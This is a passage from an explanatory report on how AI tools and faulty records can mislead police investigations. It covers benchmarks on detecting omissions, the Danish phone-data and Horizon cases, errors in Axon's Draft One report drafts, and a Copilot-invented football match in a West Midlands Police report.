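An officer might instead give the material to a language model and ask whether anything is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on an easy version of this task. In each of 4,302 tasks, the model received a poem, a sequence of numbers or a proposed change to computer code, along with a copy from which about a tenth of the lines had been deleted, and had to list the deleted lines.

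They used a score called F1, which falls when a model misses a deleted line or lists a line that is still there. A model that copied out the whole original would list every deleted line, but if a tenth of the lines had been deleted, it would score only about 18%.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, averaged 71.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also with extended reasoning, averaged 69.6%, and GPT-4o averaged 42.0%. No model scored above 40.0% on code. The researchers also tested three of the models on detecting inserted lines instead of deleted ones. All three scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Deletions were harder for the models to detect when there were fewer of them, which suggests that a single missing message would be especially hard to detect.

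Fu and colleagues suggest that language models have trouble detecting deletions because of attention, the mechanism they use to weigh the parts of a text against one another. Attention can pick out an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves nothing to pick out in the shortened version. To test this, they marked each deletion with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without extended reasoning rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and GPT-4.1-mini's rose from 35.5% to 52.1%.

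This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker would make the task easier whatever the cause. Fu and colleagues call the explanation an initial hypothesis.

Later results suggest that much of the weakness could be fixed. The project's web page, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed only the original 14 models in June 2026, with the same top score. But *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing AI tests, reran 3,278 of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. The first attempt went badly on long prompts. After the researchers switched to smaller batches, with automatic checks and reruns of failures, the model scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers.

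On code it still scored only 23.4% or 44.7%, depending on the instructions. It found 93% of the deleted lines with one set of instructions and almost all of them with the other. Its scores were low because it also listed an average of 26 or 13 lines per task that nobody had deleted, when fewer than four were missing. An officer using such a tool would miss few deletions but would waste a lot of time checking lines that were never deleted.

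Comparing two versions of a document doesn't require a language model. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program can do it line by line. Police who hold both versions should use such a program.

### When nobody has the original

In an investigation, the police usually don't have the original record. Fu and colleagues gave the models both the complete poem and the faulty recitation, but Amin has only the phone with the message already erased. Even a model with a perfect score on AbsenceBench couldn't find the missing message from Reed's friend by reading the phone, because the benchmark tests only whether a model can compare two texts.

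A model can use general knowledge to suggest what may be missing from a file. For example, it might flag that a robbery file normally includes a recording of the emergency call and that this one doesn't. Better models will make better suggestions of this kind, which may be among the most useful things they can offer an investigator. But a suggestion only helps Amin decide what to ask for. It can't show that the recording exists or what is on it.

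A model's general knowledge can also lead it to overlook a gap. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested ten models on pictures of familiar objects with an essential part removed. The models often reported the part as visible. In one case, a model zoomed in on an aircraft whose horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, was missing. The enlarged picture clearly showed that the stabiliser wasn't there, but the model concluded that the zoom had cut it off.

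If a model correctly detects that the file contains no message from Reed to the victim, it still has to determine whether that means there was no message. Min and colleagues tested this with 2,500 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same question and facts, but in only one did the evidence cover everything the question asked about. The right answer was "no" for that case and "unknown" for the other.

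Without special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly answered "no" in 40.8% of the cases where it should have answered "unknown", compared with 37.2% for Qwen3.5-9B and 76.0% for Gemma-4-12B. When the researchers explained the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning, the rates fell to between 12.4% and 27.9%. The models did worst when the text didn't say that the source was incomplete and they had to infer it from the type of source, such as a police search tool's list of "most relevant messages". In the four main set-ups, no model got more than 27.9% of these cases right. These are fairly small models, and the strongest current ones may well do better.

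Telling a model that a list is complete doesn't always work either. *ClosureBench* (2026) gave models incomplete records and a rule for what absence meant. Models tended to answer "unknown" even when the relevant list was complete under the rule, which made "false" the right answer. A vendor's accuracy figure could easily hide this problem. In the same test, a method that always interpreted absence the same way got 70% of answers right overall, but failed every time the rule should have changed its answer.

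### Why an incomplete summary looks complete

A summary is supposed to leave things out. Amin wanted the 40,000 items on Reed's phone reduced to one page, so the tool has to omit nearly all of them. If it omits the voice note about Reed sleeping on the sofa, the page will read just as well, and every sentence on it can still be true. Amin can check each one against the phone, find it correct, and approve a summary that lacks the most important fact in the case. To find the omission, she would have to go through all 40,000 items, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

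One way to check the summary is to have a second model review it, which has been tried in medicine. AI tools now draft doctors' notes from recordings of consultations. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three such tools, found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three earlier audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors.

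Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each with one sound note and one containing a single flaw, either a removed fact or an addition or alteration. A second model read the transcript of the consultation and judged the notes. Across eight versions of this set-up, the model rated the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but in 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Asking the model to look for missing information, or asking it eight times, made little difference.

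These judges had no time to reason before answering, which probably made them perform worse than they could. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar pattern when GPT-5.1, a stronger model, reviewed lists of acceptable answers. The model detected wrongly included items more often than it raised false alarms. It detected missing items no more often than it raised false alarms, and less often on one set of lists. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, so these results don't settle what the newest models can do.

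Changing the task did help. Fox and colleagues had software list the facts in the transcript first and then check whether each one appeared in the note. This gave the model something specific to look up, such as a penicillin allergy, which the question "Is anything missing?" does not. The method caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the sound ones. When a single long instruction told the model to follow the same steps, it caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Both methods still missed most of the omissions, and both failed when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

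Like a dispatch log or a serial number, the list of facts shows what should be there, so a reader can check the note for omissions. A doctor's note has fairly settled contents, but somebody has to decide which facts belong on the list for a police summary, because the importance of a message can depend on what the suspect says happened. If the software makes the list before anyone has told it that Reed claims to have been asleep at a friend's flat, it could easily leave out the voice note. Amin can do better by asking directly whether anything on the phone is relevant to where Reed slept.

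Search results and rankings can hide evidence in the same way. *Scout* (Murtuza, 2025) describes a system in which AI models go through seized emails, images and network traffic and pick out the files an investigator should check first. The system does not alter the evidence, but investigators who check only the files it picks out will find its false positives and none of its false negatives. A file ranked 9,000th is still in the collection, but nobody will open it in a busy week. Reading a random sample of the unflagged files would give some idea of what the ranking misses.

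If Amin searches Reed's phone for "asleep" and gets no results, perhaps nobody mentioned sleep, someone wrote "out cold on the sofa" instead, or the transcription tool garbled the voice note. A well-designed tool could report that it searched 38,200 of the 40,000 items and failed to read the other 1,800, so that Amin could listen to the voice notes among them.

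## What happens when police data is wrong before the AI reads it?

An AI tool can read every item in a case correctly and still give a false answer because one of the records was wrong before the tool received it. The error can happen without any dishonesty, as when a clock drifts, a program drops a line or a clerk forgets to update a list, and the wrong entry looks like all the others. If someone then hashes the file, the hash can be used to detect later changes but not the original mistake.

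Such entries get harder to notice as fewer people read the original records. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* puts the average fraud case at over four million documents, and announces trials of AI summaries that could spread to all forces in 2027. An officer who reads a summary of that many documents will probably never see the one with the error.

### The Danish phone records

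When someone makes a call, their phone connects to a mast, usually one nearby, and the phone company records the number, the time and the mast. Police use these records to estimate where the phone was. The Danish National Police used ordinary software, not AI, to convert the companies' raw data into a form investigators could use.

The program left out some data when it converted phone records. If a phone made five calls within an hour, the converted record might show four, according to Scottish Legal News' *Denmark*. In The Local's *Danish police data error may have caused wrong convictions* (2019), a chief superintendent said the fault could affect the history of a single phone and the lists of phones in an area at a given time. Police would have to check cases from 2012 to 2019, which might include unsolved cases where the restored data offered a new lead.

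Police discovered this fault and fixed it in March 2019, according to Engadget's *Bugged cell location data prompts Denmark to review 10,000 court cases* (2019). They then found another, which had tied some phones to the wrong mast and so may have linked innocent people to crime scenes. Privacy International's *Flaws in geolocation data collection jeopardise criminal proceedings in Denmark* adds that the system had connected phones to several masts at once, sometimes hundreds of kilometres apart, and had recorded the wrong origin for text messages and the wrong position for some masts.

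In August 2019, Denmark's director of public prosecutions barred prosecutors from using phone data in criminal cases for two months, according to The New York Times' *Flaws in Cellphone Evidence Prompt Review of 10,000 Verdicts in Denmark* (2019). The authorities set out to review about 10,700 cases, starting with those still before the courts and those where someone was in prison. A steering group monitored the review. Thirty-two people had left custody by the time Naked Security published *Error-laden phone location data suspended from use in Danish courts*.

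The 32 people may have been released because prosecutors couldn't justify holding them once phone data was barred from court, so the releases don't show that they were innocent. The 10,700 figure covers every case that somebody had to check, so it isn't a count of wrongful convictions. The consequences lasted for years, and in July 2021 the Danish data protection agency criticised the National Police for breaking the rules on police use of personal data and ordered them to delete the problematic records, according to JURIST's *Denmark data protection agency orders police to delete problematic personal data* (2021).

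Software could have caught some of these errors from the converted records alone. For example, a simple program could flag entries that place a phone in two locations hundreds of kilometres apart at the same time. It could not detect the dropped call from those records, because a list of four calls looks as complete as a list of five. If the missing call was the one that placed a suspect's phone on the other side of town, an AI tool reading the list would correctly report that nothing in it supported the suspect's account.

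Somebody could find the dropped call by comparing the converted list with the raw data, but that comparison wouldn't reveal every error. Naked Security describes faults in the phone companies' raw data as well as in the police software. If a company has recorded a mast in the wrong place, both the raw and converted records will show the wrong location, and someone would have to know where the mast stands to find the mistake.

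### Horizon and the presumption that the computer was right

In 1999, the Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its British branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran many of these branches and had to make up any shortfall in the accounts. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, in the Solicitors Journal, gives a figure of over 700, which seems to cover only the Post Office's own prosecutions. Courts began overturning the convictions in December 2020, and an Act of Parliament quashed most of the rest in May 2024.

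The High Court examined the system in *Bates v Post Office*, a civil claim by more than 500 subpostmasters. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years. In the older version of Horizon, such a change could look as if someone in the branch had made it. On screen, a subpostmaster could not tell their own mistake from a bug or a change made at Fujitsu.

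A change in the law made these errors harder to challenge. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept a statement produced by a computer out of court unless someone showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the statement. Parliament repealed this section on the Law Commission's advice, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Courts in England and Wales now presume that a computer was working correctly. If the defence shows that it may have been faulty, the side relying on the evidence has to prove that it was working correctly.

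A subpostmaster who wanted to rebut the presumption needed evidence of a fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. According to the Solicitors Journal, the Post Office knew of bugs that subpostmasters couldn't see and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. Many of Horizon's errors were neither obvious to subpostmasters nor their fault. The article also cites the lawyer Paul Marshall's criticism of the Law Commission for assuming that most computer errors are either obvious to the user or the user's own fault.

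Probable Futures, a research project led by Northumbria University, wants the prosecution to bear the burden of proving that software is reliable. It also wants prosecutors to acknowledge that the known errors of probabilistic tools such as face matching are evidence that can help the defence.

The government has two main replies. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* blames the Horizon convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and points out that changing the presumption would not stop anyone from misleading a court. It also warns that cases could take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. The delay would matter, given how many prosecutions now use computer records. The point about dishonesty is weaker, because an organisation that has to prove its system reliable must look for faults, including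 ones nobody there has noticed, whereas the presumption lets it wait for the defendant to find them.

### What the government has done since 2025

In 2022 the previous government had no plans to review the presumption, but the present one asked for views on it between January and April 2025. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detector, and to exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records. The reform would therefore not cover photographs, video, messages and phone extraction reports, which are what police AI tools mostly read. In the invented robbery case, it might apply to the face match that ranked Owen Reed first, but not to the shop video used for the match or the copy of Reed's phone.

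In March 2026, peers debated an amendment from Baroness Chakrabarti that would have gone further by abolishing the presumption (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Courts could still have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. The minister, Baroness Levitt, preferred to change the rules of court procedure, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

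Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, was willing to give the minister the benefit of the doubt but objected that the presumption would remain. He cited a letter in which Levitt described stricter rules in France, which requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and Germany, which requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He observed that criminal courts in both countries still function. In Westminster Brief's text of the debate, another peer asked how someone harmed by a computer fault could make their case without access to the system. New court rules will be of limited use to defendants if they don't answer that question.

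The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the criminal courts' rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked, according to the minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026*. Members approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers. These are meant to promote compliance with two existing sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. One of them, section 129, already requires proof that information supplied by a person was accurate if a machine's statement depends on it. So the drafts seem better suited to dealing with a figure that somebody typed in wrongly than with a bug in the program that added the figures up.

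The next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made at the end of June, did not change the part on hearsay, where such provisions would naturally go. The presumption was still in place eighteen months after the call for evidence opened.

### An arrest on a warrant that no longer existed

*Herring v. United States*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2009, arose from a warrant record that nobody had updated. In July 2004 Bennie Dean Herring went to the sheriff's department in Coffee County, Alabama, to collect something from his impounded truck. An investigator who knew him asked a clerk to check for warrants. Coffee County had none, so the clerk rang neighbouring Dale County, where another clerk found a computer record of an active warrant for failing to appear in court.

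The investigator stopped Herring as he drove away and arrested him. A search turned up methamphetamine in his pocket and a pistol in his vehicle. He could not lawfully have the pistol because of an earlier felony conviction. Meanwhile, the Dale County clerk couldn't find the paper warrant to fax over. A court had recalled it five months earlier, but nobody had corrected the database. The clerk called back within about fifteen minutes, but the search was already over.

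American courts can exclude evidence that police obtain through an unconstitutional search, mainly to deter such searches. The Supreme Court assumed that Herring's arrest was unconstitutional but held, by five votes to four, that the prosecution could still use the drugs and the gun. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the mistake was isolated negligence, only indirectly connected to the arrest, so excluding the evidence would deter too little to justify letting a guilty person go free. The result could be different if police had falsified the records, been reckless in keeping them, or allowed errors to become routine.

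Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, thought the threat of losing evidence would give police a good reason to keep their databases accurate. She also asked how a defendant without money could show that errors in a police database were routine. The subpostmasters had a similar difficulty because the organisation that kept the records also held most of the information about how often those records were wrong.

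No AI was involved in Herring's arrest, but the database entry wrongly listed the warrant as active, and any software that read it correctly would have repeated the error. The mistake came to light as soon as someone looked for the paper file. A number-plate camera linked to the same database could have led officers to stop Herring's truck without anyone phoning a clerk.

### A clock that runs seven minutes fast

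A wrong time can do as much harm as a wrong name. Suppose a thief snatches a bag outside a supermarket at 20:53. The supermarket's camera films the theft, but the recorder's clock runs seven minutes fast, so the time on the picture is 21:00. A face match leads police to Nadia Cole, who says she was buying food at a takeaway when the bag was stolen. She is telling the truth, and her bank's record shows a card payment there at 20:53. The takeaway is six minutes' walk from the supermarket.

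An officer gives the video and the bank record to an AI tool and asks for a timeline. The first two rows of this table show the evidence the tool received, and the last row shows a record that the police have not yet asked for.

| Event | Source of the time | Recorded time | True time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cole pays at the takeaway | Bank | 20:53 | 20:53 |
| Thief takes the bag | Supermarket recorder | 21:00 | 20:53 |
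| Number 12 bus stops outside the supermarket | Bus company's satellite tracking | 20:57 | 20:57 |

According to the recorded times, Cole had seven minutes between paying for her food and the theft, and the walk to the supermarket takes six. The tool reports that she had time to commit it. Her alibi now makes her look more suspicious, because she appears to have lied about where she was. In fact, the payment and the theft happened in the same minute, so if Cole was the person using the card, she can't be the thief.

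The tool read the times and did the arithmetic correctly. An officer who checks the timeline against the evidence will find the same times the tool reported, 21:00 on the video and 20:53 in the bank record. The two records also don't contradict each other, so software has nothing to flag.

The bus pulls up in the background of the same video when the camera's clock shows 21:04, but the bus company's tracking record has it stopping there at 20:57. The bus company doesn't take its time from the supermarket's recorder, so the seven-minute difference is good evidence that one of the two clocks is wrong. The recorder is more likely to be wrong, because satellite tracking normally comes with an accurate time. Subtracting seven minutes from 21:00 puts the theft at 20:53 and restores Cole's alibi.

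An officer can do an easier check when collecting the video. If the recorder shows 14:37 and an accurate clock shows 14:30, the officer can photograph the two together and note the difference. This gives the error on the day of collection, whereas the bus gives the error on the night of the theft. If the shop had reset the recorder's clock in the meantime, the photograph would show two matching times, and the officer might wrongly conclude that the time on the video was right.

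A better model could help here if it had the tracking record. It might recognise the bus in the video, look up when it stopped and compare that time with the video's timestamp, which few officers would have time to do for every clip. Without the tracking record or something like it, the model could not detect that the clock was fast.

### Records that agree because they share a source

Suppose a supermarket has four cameras and all of them show a theft at 21:00. If all four feed the same recorder, they share its clock, so together they are no better evidence of the time than one camera would be.

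The difference is easy to put in numbers. Say that one recorder in ten has a wrong clock. If the four cameras used four separate recorders, and the clocks went wrong independently, the chance that all four were wrong would be

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000, and the chance that they were all wrong by the same seven minutes would be smaller still. With one shared recorder, the chance that all four are wrong is one in ten, exactly as it would be with a single camera. The extra cameras may still help with other questions, such as what the thief was wearing, because each one filmed the scene from its own angle.

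Copying makes the problem worse. An officer writes "21:00" in a report after watching the video. A colleague asks a witness what they saw "at nine o'clock", and the witness repeats the time in a statement. The arrest record takes the time from the report. An AI tool that searches the file now finds the time in four places and may well describe it as corroborated, although all four entries come from the video's inaccurate clock.

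In the real cases too, several sources could agree and all be wrong because they relied on the same data. In Herring's case, two sheriff's departments agreed that there was a warrant, but Coffee County was relying on what Dale County had read from the database. In Denmark, if investigators had made a list of calls and a map of a phone's movements from the conversion program's output, both would have contained its errors. A Horizon shortfall could appear in the branch accounts, an auditor's report and a demand for repayment. The subpostmaster could even have signed the accounts that showed it, because subpostmasters had to sign them off to keep trading.

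Appeals over Capture, a program that some branches used before Horizon, still raise the question of whether other evidence was independent of the computer. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, has sent two Capture convictions to the Court of Appeal. Flinders, in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, reports that the Post Office opposes the appeals. Its chairman says that it's unclear how far the prosecutions relied on Capture, and that there seems to be evidence unrelated to it. The government's Horizon Compensation Advisory Board has rejected the Post Office's arguments as neither balanced nor persuasive. If the other evidence consists of documents based on Capture's figures, it can't show that the figures were right.

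When records share a source, disagreement between them is more informative than agreement. If two copies of the same entry differ, at least one must be wrong, and software can find such differences quickly. Software could also group records by origin and count each origin once, if someone had noted where each record came from. The arrest record in Cole's case might cite the officer's report, but the witness's statement probably wouldn't record that the words "nine o'clock" came from the officer who asked the question.

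## What errors do the AI tools themselves introduce?

An AI tool can introduce a mistake even when the evidence it receives is sound. The risk is especially high with tools that write text, because people may treat that text as a record of what happened. Police report-drafting software, for example, works in several steps, and each can introduce a different kind of mistake.

### From a recording to a signed report

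Axon, an American body camera maker, sells a report-writing tool called Draft One. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the camera uploads its audio when the officer stops recording, and software transcribes it. About five minutes later, the officer can ask for a draft.

The officer selects one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length of roughly 200 to 800 words. The software then suggests details that may be missing from the transcript. The officer can respond, add typed or spoken notes, or skip this step. A language model then writes a narrative from the transcript and the officer's additions, normally in the first person. Where the audio lacks something the report needs, the draft has a gap marked "INSERT", which the officer must fill or delete before submitting the report.

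The officer edits the draft and types their name under a statement. In Axon's standard wording, the officer states that they have reviewed the report in detail, believe it accurately represents their recollection and are willing to testify to its accuracy. The report is then the officer's account, even if software wrote most of it.

Truleo's software starts in much the same way. In an article for Police Magazine, the company describes extracting the audio from body-camera video, transcribing it and analysing the transcript with language models.

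Many people who rely on a report will never watch the video. Michael White, who leads an Arizona State University team evaluating Truleo, says in Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?* that police departments, communities and prosecutors can often review less than 5% of the footage. If the officer misses a mistake in the draft, there may be nobody else to catch it.

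### Mistakes at each step

In an invented example, Officer Lane answers a call about a fight between two brothers, Carl and Joe. A television is on in the next room. The table shows how five moments from the visit could end up in the draft.

| In the room | In the transcript | In the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Joe says "I didn't push him" | "I did push him" | Joe admitted pushing Carl |
| A television character shouts "He's got a gun" | The same words, attributed to Carl | Carl said that Joe had a gun |
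| Joe says "yeah" while Lane repeats Carl's complaint | "Yeah" | Joe agreed that he had started the fight |
| Nobody mentions alcohol, and Joe is sober | Nothing | Joe appeared to be drunk |
| Carl has a fresh bruise on his arm, which nobody mentions | Nothing | Nothing |

Joe's denial became an admission because the transcription software lost half a word. The transcript contains the same mistake, so Lane could find it only by listening to the recording or remembering what Joe said.

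The software transcribed the shout from the television correctly but attributed it to the wrong speaker. A person in the room would immediately know where the shout came from, but software working from a single audio recording has to infer the source from the voices and the context.

An AI tool might also misinterpret words that were transcribed correctly. People often say "yeah" just to show that they are listening, and in an investigation of Draft One, EFF, an American digital rights group, asks whether the software might interpret it as agreement or even a confession.

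Nothing in the recording supports the statement that Joe was drunk. Language models produce text that is likely to follow what they have been given, and reports of fights often mention drink. An invention like this is usually called a hallucination. Lane can find it by checking each statement against the transcript, but that takes time, and the sentence won't look out of place.

Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI-Generated Police Reports* (2025) mentions AI-generated reports that referred to officers who were never at the scene. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* describes emails, obtained by Forbes, from officers in Lafayette, Indiana, who tested Form One, an Axon product that fills in forms. They complained that it struggled with names and number plates even when someone had stated them clearly on camera. One officer wrote that a form that used to take 30 seconds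 now took three minutes because of the errors.

The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, cites customer reports that Axon's drafting tool, Draft One, performs worse with long interviews, pursuits and traffic accidents, and when radio chatter or other conversations intrude. It also describes a study in which 92 senior officers rated 80 reports without knowing which 20 came from Draft One. They rated those 20 as less accurate, a difference that would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. The ratings reflect how accurate the reports seemed to the officers, and comparing the reports with the footage might give a different result.

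Translation can also change a speaker's meaning. Axon's *Draft One Product Card* advertises support for mixed English and Spanish audio, but the May 2026 user guide lists only English and advises officers to translate aloud. If an officer mistranslates a witness's words, the draft will repeat the error.

Officers can also combine transcripts from several cameras in one draft. Because the draft is normally in the first person, something only a colleague saw could appear as "I saw". By signing the report, Lane would then be vouching for another officer's observation, and might have to testify to it.

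Better transcription and models should reduce all these errors, but they won't help with Carl's bruise, because the recording of the conversation contains nothing about it.

### What the sound leaves out

Draft One processes a recording's audio but not its video. Axon warns that a draft can't include anything that nobody said aloud, so a nod, a clenched fist or a knife on a table will be missing unless somebody mentions it or the officer adds it. Axon therefore advises officers to describe what they see and do while recording, repeat what people tell them, and ask plenty of questions.

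This advice should produce fuller drafts, but it also gives the officer's spoken words more weight. Suppose Lane shouts "stop resisting" while Joe is lying still. The transcript now contains evidence of resistance, and a model that has only the transcript can't check that evidence against the video, which might show that Joe never moved.

Some products, including Code Four, a newer rival to Draft One, use both audio and video, according to The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025). Such a tool might well detect Carl's bruise if the camera had been pointing at his arm. But David Ferguson of the Utah Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the newspaper that AI might misinterpret people's body language and expressions, particularly in minority communities. If Lane smelled alcohol on Joe's breath, only Lane can report it, because a camera doesn't record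 smells.

The officer's memory is an important check on an AI-drafted report, but reading the draft may change what the officer remembers. David Ferguson compares this to people discussing an event and absorbing one another's observations. An officer could then testify sincerely to something that the software put in the report.

An officer may not be able to play the recording. When a police force creates a new user role in Axon's evidence system, permission to view video and hear audio is off by default. Someone in that role can still read transcripts and, if the force allows it, use Draft One. They could compare a draft with its transcript, but they could not discover that Joe had said "didn't".

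### The officer who turned into a frog

In the best-known error of this kind, an AI-written police report in Heber City, Utah, said that an officer had turned into a frog. A sergeant there explained in December 2025 that the software had picked up the sound of *The Princess and the Frog*, a Disney film playing in the background, according to FOX 13's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*.

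It isn't clear which program made the mistake, or even which police department it happened in. Heber City was testing both Code Four and Draft One, and FOX 13 doesn't say which was responsible, though WDBO, a Florida radio station, names Draft One. But Heber City's police chief had already told the city council a similar story in late October, before the department's trial began. According to The Park Record, the chief had heard about the report from a son-in-law in the West Jordan police. In that version, the report also included a magic book that granted wishes, and the film was something like *Harry Potter*. There may have been two incidents, or one story may have spread from one department to another.

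Anyone who read the draft would have noticed the frog. A crime drama in the background would be more dangerous, because a line such as "he went for the gun" could easily belong in a police report. The frog became news because it was absurd, so it is little evidence of how often software turns background speech into believable text.

KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026) reports that the city's police department now uses AI to write reports from body-camera footage. The police chief says that a report that could take an hour now takes about ten minutes, and that officers review the results.

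### What happens to the first draft

An investigator would want to compare the first draft with the signed report to find out whether the software or the officer introduced a mistake. This used to be impossible with Draft One. When EFF investigated the tool in 2025, the draft disappeared once the officer copied the text and closed the window. An Axon product manager had said in a public discussion that this was "by design", because the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors.

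Axon has since changed this in part. Its guide describes a feature, due for release in December 2025, that lets American police forces keep the original draft. Axon presents the feature as a response to new laws, such as California's requirement that police keep the first AI draft. The setting is off by default, so first drafts will still not be kept unless a force turns it on. The system then saves the version the officer saw before editing, but not the versions between that and the final report.

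The audit trail now records more than it used to, but still not everything. It shows who asked for a draft, which recordings they used, the incident type and charge level they entered, and whether they signed the statement. These records can expose some evasions. Unless a force changes the settings, Draft One won't write reports on felonies or incidents involving an arrest. An officer could get round this by entering a less serious charge, but the log would show the blocked request followed by the new one.

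Police forces can also now produce a report of all their officers' use of Draft One. In 2025, the Lafayette police told EFF that they couldn't list the reports written with the tool. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, could find more than 3,000 of its own, but only because it required a disclosure at the end of each one and could search for the words "draft one".

The log shows whether an officer typed or dictated notes before the software wrote the draft, but it does not contain the notes themselves. An officer can also copy short passages, up to half the draft in total, before having to sign the statement. Law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson writes in FlaglerLive that some officers pasted AI text into reports they presented as their own, and that their chiefs didn't know which reports AI had drafted.

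Axon offers two settings to make officers read their drafts. One inserts absurd errors, such as an international spy network of trained squirrels, which the officer must remove before submitting the report. The other requires or recommends changes to between 10% and 40% of the words. An officer can satisfy either setting without comparing the draft with the recording. Lane could delete the squirrel error and still leave in Joe's false admission, and moving words around counts towards the percentage changed.

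The planted errors also take time to find. The sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, considered them necessary but found that they reduced the time saved. It decided not to keep Draft One after its trial. In Heber City, the setting that inserts the errors was off, and the police chief told The Park Record that he hadn't known it existed.

### A football match that never took place

A general-purpose chatbot can introduce errors even when it isn't interpreting a recording. In Britain, Microsoft Copilot generated a fictitious football match that later appeared in a police report.

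Aston Villa, a Birmingham football club, was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. On 16 October, a safety advisory group, in which the city council, the police and others discuss the risks of an event, decided to exclude Maccabi's fans, as West Midlands Police had recommended. The decision caused a national row, and the group met again on 24 October to reconsider.

The police's written report for that meeting stated that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. Sir Andy Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, his letter to the Home Secretary as head of the police inspectorate, reported that someone from the force had traced the claim to a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

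The hallucinated match wasn't in the police briefing on the day of the original decision, so it doesn't fully explain why the fans were banned. But AI may have influenced the group earlier. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that a police letter of 10 October contained questionable claims about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam, some of which came from an AI search.

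Several people had a chance to catch the invented match, and any of them could have done so by looking up Maccabi's past fixtures. A senior commander prepared the report, and the most senior level of the force approved it. The inspectorate found that some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence structure and the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. The Committee criticised the safety group for not challenging the evidence enough.

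On 1 December, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the parliamentary Committee that the match had come from "social media scraping" and denied that AI was responsible. On 6 January, he said that the force did not use AI and that the source was a Google search. Six days later, he wrote to correct this, saying that he had since learned about Copilot and had honestly believed what he said before.

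The Committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. But it criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", since others in the force knew by 6 January and MPs had asked him about AI five weeks earlier. Further evidence suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorised. Guildford retired in January. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog, is investigating him and three other officers and staff for possible gross misconduct, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

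Copilot did not cause all the errors in the report. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies, including a claim that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told the inspectorate that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. Guildford later described the figure as a "professional assumption". The report also accused Maccabi fans of throwing innocent people into the river, but the Dutch police said the person thrown into the water was a Maccabi supporter.

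Cooke attributed the overall picture partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The Committee saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam had also come from Copilot, but did not identify the source of each claim in its report. A reader of the police document would have found the invented match and the assumed number of officers equally believable, because nothing in the wording showed that the match came from a machine and the number from a person.

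### Two inquiries in Derbyshire

Two inquiries into officers in Derbyshire raise the possibility of deliberate misuse, but so far both concern only allegations.

In June 2026, Derbyshire police announced a criminal investigation into an allegation of perverting the course of justice, after an officer allegedly used AI to create evidential material in a number of cases. The force had taken the officer off frontline duties but had made no arrests, according to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026). The Crown Prosecution Service was contacting defence teams and courts in cases that might be affected, Henrys reported for the broadcaster LBC in *Police officer being investigated ‘for using AI to create evidential material’*.

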